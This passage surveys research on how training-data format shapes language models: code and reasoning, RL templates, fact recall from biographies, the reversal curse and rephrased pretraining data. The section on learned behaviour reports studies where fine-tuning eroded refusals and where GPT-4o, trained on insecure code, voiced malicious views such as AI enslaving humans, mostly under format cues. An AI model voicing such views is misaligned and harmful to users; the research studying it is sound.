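Program code separates structure from meaning more cleanly than English does, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what a program computes. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines which property of code improves models' reasoning when they train on it. The researchers prepared matching sets of instructions in ten programming languages and damaged either the structure or the meaning of the code. They then fine-tuned models from five families on each version, running 3,331 experiments.

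Damaging the structure hurt performance more than damaging the meaning, especially on maths and coding tasks. This broadly agrees with the results for shuffled maths solutions. However, pseudocode and flowcharts could work as well as real code, and versions with the same information in fewer tokens often did as well or better. The exact syntax is therefore not essential, and "structure" must mean something more like the order and grouping of operations.

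Some corrupted code with misleading content also remained competitive, provided it kept the surface regularities of code. This fits better with the idea that code-like examples draw out something the model already has than with the idea that models learn reasoning by following what the code does. Python helped more with reasoning in ordinary language, while Java and Rust helped more with maths.

### Reinforcement learning and the template it starts from

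In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero from a pretrained model, without first training it on worked solutions. Other teams copied the method, often with Qwen2.5 models, and reported large gains in maths.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested these models before reinforcement learning by giving them the same questions in different templates, the fixed text that surrounds a question. The R1 template describes a conversation and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer between separate tags. The Qwen-Math template includes an instruction to reason step by step and mark the final answer clearly. The scores are averages over five maths tests, and the models were not trained between measurements.

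| Format of the question | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| four worked examples first | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

The larger model scored 0% in the R1 template and 38.2% with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers, so a bare question would already be familiar. The Llama and DeepSeek models they tested were instead more likely to answer the question when it came in the R1 template.

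A template can thus make reinforcement learning look more productive than it is. Let B be the original model's score in the training template, B* its best score in any format, and R its score after training. Then

R − B = (R − B*) + (B* − B)

The last term is the part of the gain that a better prompt would have given without training. For the 7B model in the R1 template, it is at least 38.2 points. Liu and colleagues say that a mismatch between model and template can destroy reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds, so by their account some of the gain from training is recovered ability.

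Training the 7B model with the Qwen-Math template raised its AIME 2024 score in that template from 16.7% to 43.3%. Removing the template from the untrained model raised its average score by only about 12 points, so the template is unlikely to account for the whole 27-point rise.

Two other supposed signs of learned reasoning, the "aha moment" and longer answers, also have simpler explanations. DeepSeek used the term "aha moment" for the point in training when R1-Zero began to stop and reconsider its work. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model behind R1-Zero, already wrote phrases of this kind. The training formula divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length, so long wrong answers are penalised less per token than short ones. This may partly explain why answers grew longer. Correcting the formula stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer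 without harming the model's reasoning.

In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths but did not consistently make the reasoning traces more valid, and sometimes made them less valid.

### When a learned behaviour appears

Format can also determine whether a model shows something it has learned. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can make such models refuse less often. They found that the size of this effect depended heavily on the prompt template, and that it was much smaller when they fine-tuned without a safety instruction and added one only when the model was in use.

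That goes against the usual advice to use the same template in training and testing. A plausible explanation is that some effects of fine-tuning depend on the training template, so with a different template the model falls back more on its earlier behaviour, including its refusals.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that a harmful behaviour depended on format in a similar way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so more often when asked to format its answer like code. In another experiment, they trained models to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations. These models gave misaligned answers only when the format of the questions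 resembled that of the training examples.

What the model learned also depended on the meaning of the examples. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, the model didn't become broadly misaligned, although the code was the same. The format of the question affected how often a misaligned model showed what it had learned, so an evaluation that uses only one format could miss the misalignment.

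A trivial change to the input can greatly affect a fine-tuned model. Alderete and colleagues trained safety classifiers that lost 8 to 23 points of accuracy on prompts written in capital letters, but changes to spacing and quotation marks barely affected the comparison between training methods.

### Old abilities under a thin layer

All of these studies infer the effects of fine-tuning from the model's answers. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the models' internals as well in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used small models on artificial tasks such as counting symbols, including some models whose weights they compiled from a known program. They therefore knew which ability each model had before fine-tuning and could check how fine-tuning affected it.

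Fine-tuning often made an ability seem to disappear, but probes could still recover the relevant quantities from the activations, and removing a few neurons could bring the ability back. Jain and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had usually added a thin "wrapper" over the original circuits, which affected when the model used them but left most of them intact. When they retrained a model on a task that needed the hidden ability, the ability returned after far fewer examples than learning it from scratch would take.

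This suggests a test for the mT5 model that answered everything with "True" or "False". If a few trivia examples restored its earlier score, the model had probably kept its knowledge but stopped using it after fine-tuning. If it needed as many examples as a model that had never had the knowledge, fine-tuning had erased that knowledge.

A wrapper would also explain why a few thousand reformatted answers can change a model's style, and why a different template can bring back its refusals. It is a less obvious explanation for models that learn to write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Their original circuits may be just as intact, but each now runs many more times, on intermediate results the model has written.

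## Rewording and reordering facts

Fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions about a fact from pretraining only if the model stored that fact in a form it can retrieve when questioned. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that this depends on how the training text presents the fact. They invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. Each biography has one sentence per attribute and starts with a sentence like "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". Later sentences use "she" instead of her name.

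A network with 124 million weights was trained from scratch on everyone's biographies, then fine-tuned on questions and answers about half of the people. It was tested on the same kinds of question about the other half, whose biographies were in its training data but who had not appeared in any of the training questions.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| one, with the sentences in a standard order | 9.7% |
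| one, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| one wording in five random orders | 70% |
| five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the network memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute appeared, it predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time, yet it could answer few questions about the same attributes. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but answered only 33% of those questions correctly. A network of 682 million weights that read every biography 1,350 times also failed at the questions.

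The gain came when the same person's facts appeared in several versions. Random order doesn't help by itself. In the second row, sentence order varies from person to person, but each person has only one version.

### Tying an attribute to a name

In the standard order, Anya's employer always follows her name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. The network can predict her employer from all of that text without linking the employer to her name in particular, but a question gives only her name. When the sentences appear in several orders, her name is the only detail that always comes before her employer.

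Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by using probes to read each attribute from the activations at six points in the biography, one just before each attribute. With one standard biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where it reached nearly 100%. With five differently worded biographies per person, each with the facts in random order, probes for all six attributes were nearly perfect from the first point, before the text had stated any of them.

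With five wordings in the standard order, the employer was still almost as hard to predict at the first point (5.5%), because the same attributes came before it. In another dataset, the pairs of sentences moved around, but the subject always followed the university. Probes on that dataset predicted the subject much better once the university had appeared.

The second kind of probe used only the person's full name as input. Its accuracy closely tracked the network's accuracy on questions across the different versions of the data, so the network probably uses the information the probe reads. The two kinds of training text therefore seem to have produced different algorithms for recalling the same facts, one that goes directly from the name to the attribute and one that depends on the text in between.

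Rewording and reordering facts helps by varying the format, whereas in the arithmetic experiments researchers wrote every example in one format and compared formats to find the best. If the sentences always appear in the same order, the network can rely on a fixed sequence of clues, and adding a second order makes those clues unreliable. The random spaces in Shen and colleagues' sums may have helped for a similar reason.

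Varying the biographies of some people can also help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one randomly ordered biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were in random order.

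### More formats or more data?

Five biographies contain five times as much text as one, so the gain might come from extra data. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) sets out two comparisons for a network that reads U tokens of text R times. The data-matched baseline reads the same U tokens once, while the compute-matched baseline reads R × U different tokens once and so does as much training as the network that repeats its text.

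Allen-Zhu and Li trained every network in the table for 80,000 steps, enough for about 540 passes over a single biography or 108 passes over each of five, so each fact appeared equally often. The varied versions contained more distinct text, but in the fourth row that text was the same six statements rearranged, and accuracy still rose to 70%. Adding unrelated text was not enough in a related test with biographies written by a language model. Half of the training text came from Wikipedia and books, and the network still struggled to answer questions about people.

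Extra repetition can also improve recall of the trained wording without improving recall from new wording. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained a model with 600 million weights to produce the address of the web page that fits a query. After 16 exposures to each query and its address, the model ranked the right address first for 67.4% of its training queries. On new queries for the same set of pages, accuracy fell from 17.9% after two exposures to 14.5% after 16.

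The kind of variety also matters. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) kept the number of training tokens fixed and wrote some of the facts as requests instead of statements. It then used a list format that was not in the training data to test 300 other facts that the network had seen only as statements.

| How the training text presents the facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
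| all as statements | 0.0% |
| 1% as requests | 12.2% |
| 5% as requests | 38.1% |
| 20% as requests | 74.4% |
| 5% as reworded statements instead | 0.3% |

These are averages over eight seeds. Adding variety without requests (last row) gave almost no improvement. Allen-Zhu and Li got a similar benefit from mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining. Accuracy on the other half was then 86.6%, even with one biography per person.

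Rewording can still help with other uses of a fact. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on varied examples did better than models trained on one repeated statement at questions that required applying the fact, combining it with another or reasoning about a counterfactual. Varied recall and paraphrase prompts helped even when the training data contained no worked examples of applying the fact.

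### Facts learned in one direction

All of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies begin with the person's name, and the questions give the name and ask for an attribute. Recalling the name from an attribute is much harder. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion weights) on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty put the description first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all of which kept the same order.

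| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the models had learned a fact with the name before the description, prompting them with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one. Training on other facts in both orders, to teach the models to reverse them, didn't help. Models can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt, so the failure lies in how they store the fact, not in an inability to reverse the relation.

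Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they gave it one of those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. They treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

Next-token prediction offers an explanation. For a name A and a description B, the chain rule works in either order:

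P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

If the name A always comes before the description B, training adjusts the network's estimate of P(B | A) but doesn't train it to estimate P(A | B). In principle, one could find the name by trying every candidate and choosing the one that makes the description most probable, but the network doesn't run that search when it answers. Berglund and colleagues suggest that an update on "A is B" may add information about B to the network's representation of A, without any corresponding pressure to change its representation of B.

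In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer with fixed attention. After training in only one direction, the model gives the correct name exactly the same score as the other names when tested in the reverse direction.

### Reversing the text but not the names

One remedy is to train on the text in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on each example once in the usual order and once reversed. If an example ends with "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer", reversing the word order makes it begin "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". Their better method keeps names whole, so the reversed text begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to".

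They tested both on artificial facts linking pairs of made-up names. The training data had every pair in the forward direction and half of the pairs in the backward direction, and the test covered the missing backward pairs.

| Training text | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| usual order only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| plus every word reversed | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| plus reversed text with names whole | 100% | 100% | 100% |

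In the biographies, reversing the names along with the rest of the text kept the network from recalling full names. Given all six of a person's attributes, a network trained on word-by-word reversals produced the last name 99.3% of the time but never the full name. A network trained on reversals that kept names whole produced the full name 99.0% of the time but the last name by itself only 0.3% of the time. Each network could produce a name only by starting with the word that came first in the reversed text.

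Neither network could identify a person from the birth date alone. Reversed biographies also have a fixed order, with the name after all the attributes, so the network associates the name with their combination, much as it associated the employer with the preceding text in the original biographies.

Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on ordinary text and compared them with both kinds of baseline. The model with reversed text was trained on one trillion tokens forwards and the same trillion backwards. Most of the reversed text was reversed word by word, but 5% of it kept names whole. In the last column, a question counts as answered if any of ten attempts was right.

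| Pretraining | Match | Finds the celebrity from the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens forwards | same data | 3.2% |
| 2 trillion tokens forwards | same compute | 3.9% |
| 1 trillion tokens in both directions | – | 10.4% |

Training forwards on twice as much text improved answers to reverse questions less than training on the same text both forwards and backwards. On nine general benchmarks, the best form of reversal averaged 48.8%, compared with 47.5% for forward training on the same data and 49.4% for forward training with the same compute. Reversal was useful when text was scarce, but when more text was available, training forwards on it was slightly better for general ability.

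### Reversal in newer models

The reversal curse persists in a 2025 model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on new facts, many of them given in both directions, and tested it on the rest. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy was near 0%. It rose to 45.0% on invented celebrities when each training example began with a copy of the sentence that had some words blanked out. Accuracy went back to 0% if the blanks never covered the first-named person or thing, so the improvement depended on the model practising predicting it from the rest of the sentence.

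The model's representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A linear probe couldn't distinguish the offset between them from the offset between two unrelated facts. This suggests that the model stored the answer to the reverse question separately instead of learning one fact it could use in both directions, although a linear probe would miss a nonlinear link.

The celebrities' varied biographies improved recall for people with one biography each, but seeing other facts in both directions didn't make a one-way fact reversible. A likely reason is that every biography already trains the network to predict attributes after the name, and variety only strengthens that link, but nothing in a one-way fact trains the network to predict the name after the description.

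Ma and colleagues found a partial exception that depends on wording. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented marriages, each stated in one direction, and added sentences that are true by definition. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help at all, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised accuracy on reverse questions to about 50%. Neither sentence contains information about who is married to whom, but the second makes the model produce Alice's name from a phrase that refers to her husband, which is close to what the test requires. The result is fragile. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, and from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names.

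Some swapped sentences aren't fair tests of the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". For example, "Paris is a city" doesn't imply that a city is Paris, so a model that doesn't reverse it is correct. Large models may also seem less affected because their training text states well-known facts many times and in both directions. Rarely stated facts are more likely to reveal the problem.

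### Rephrased pretraining text

Developers can't write templates for every fact on the web, but they can have a language model rewrite web pages. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) mixed original pages with versions in other styles, such as questions and answers. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on such a mixture predicted a varied collection of text better than models trained on twice as much real text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports that adding rewritten pages worked about as well as starting with twice as much raw text.

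Some of these gains come from turning poor pages into good ones, rather than from presenting the same facts in more than one form. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) separates rewriting a page as clear prose like Wikipedia's, which amounts to choosing a better format, from turning it into questions and answers. In the best mixtures in *Recycling the Web*, only 18.3% of the selected documents appeared in both original and rewritten form. The rest of the rewritten text came from low-quality pages that developers would normally discard, so the training data included only one version of most of it.

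Newer studies control more of these differences. *RePro* (2025) rewards its rewriting model for improving a page's quality, preserving its meaning and structure, and limiting its length. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) fixes the training budget at 10 billion tokens and compares sources of different quality. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varies the instructions, the rewriting model and the source text separately. To measure the effect of variety itself, researchers would also need to compare training on one rewrite of each page, repeated five times, with training on five different rewrites.
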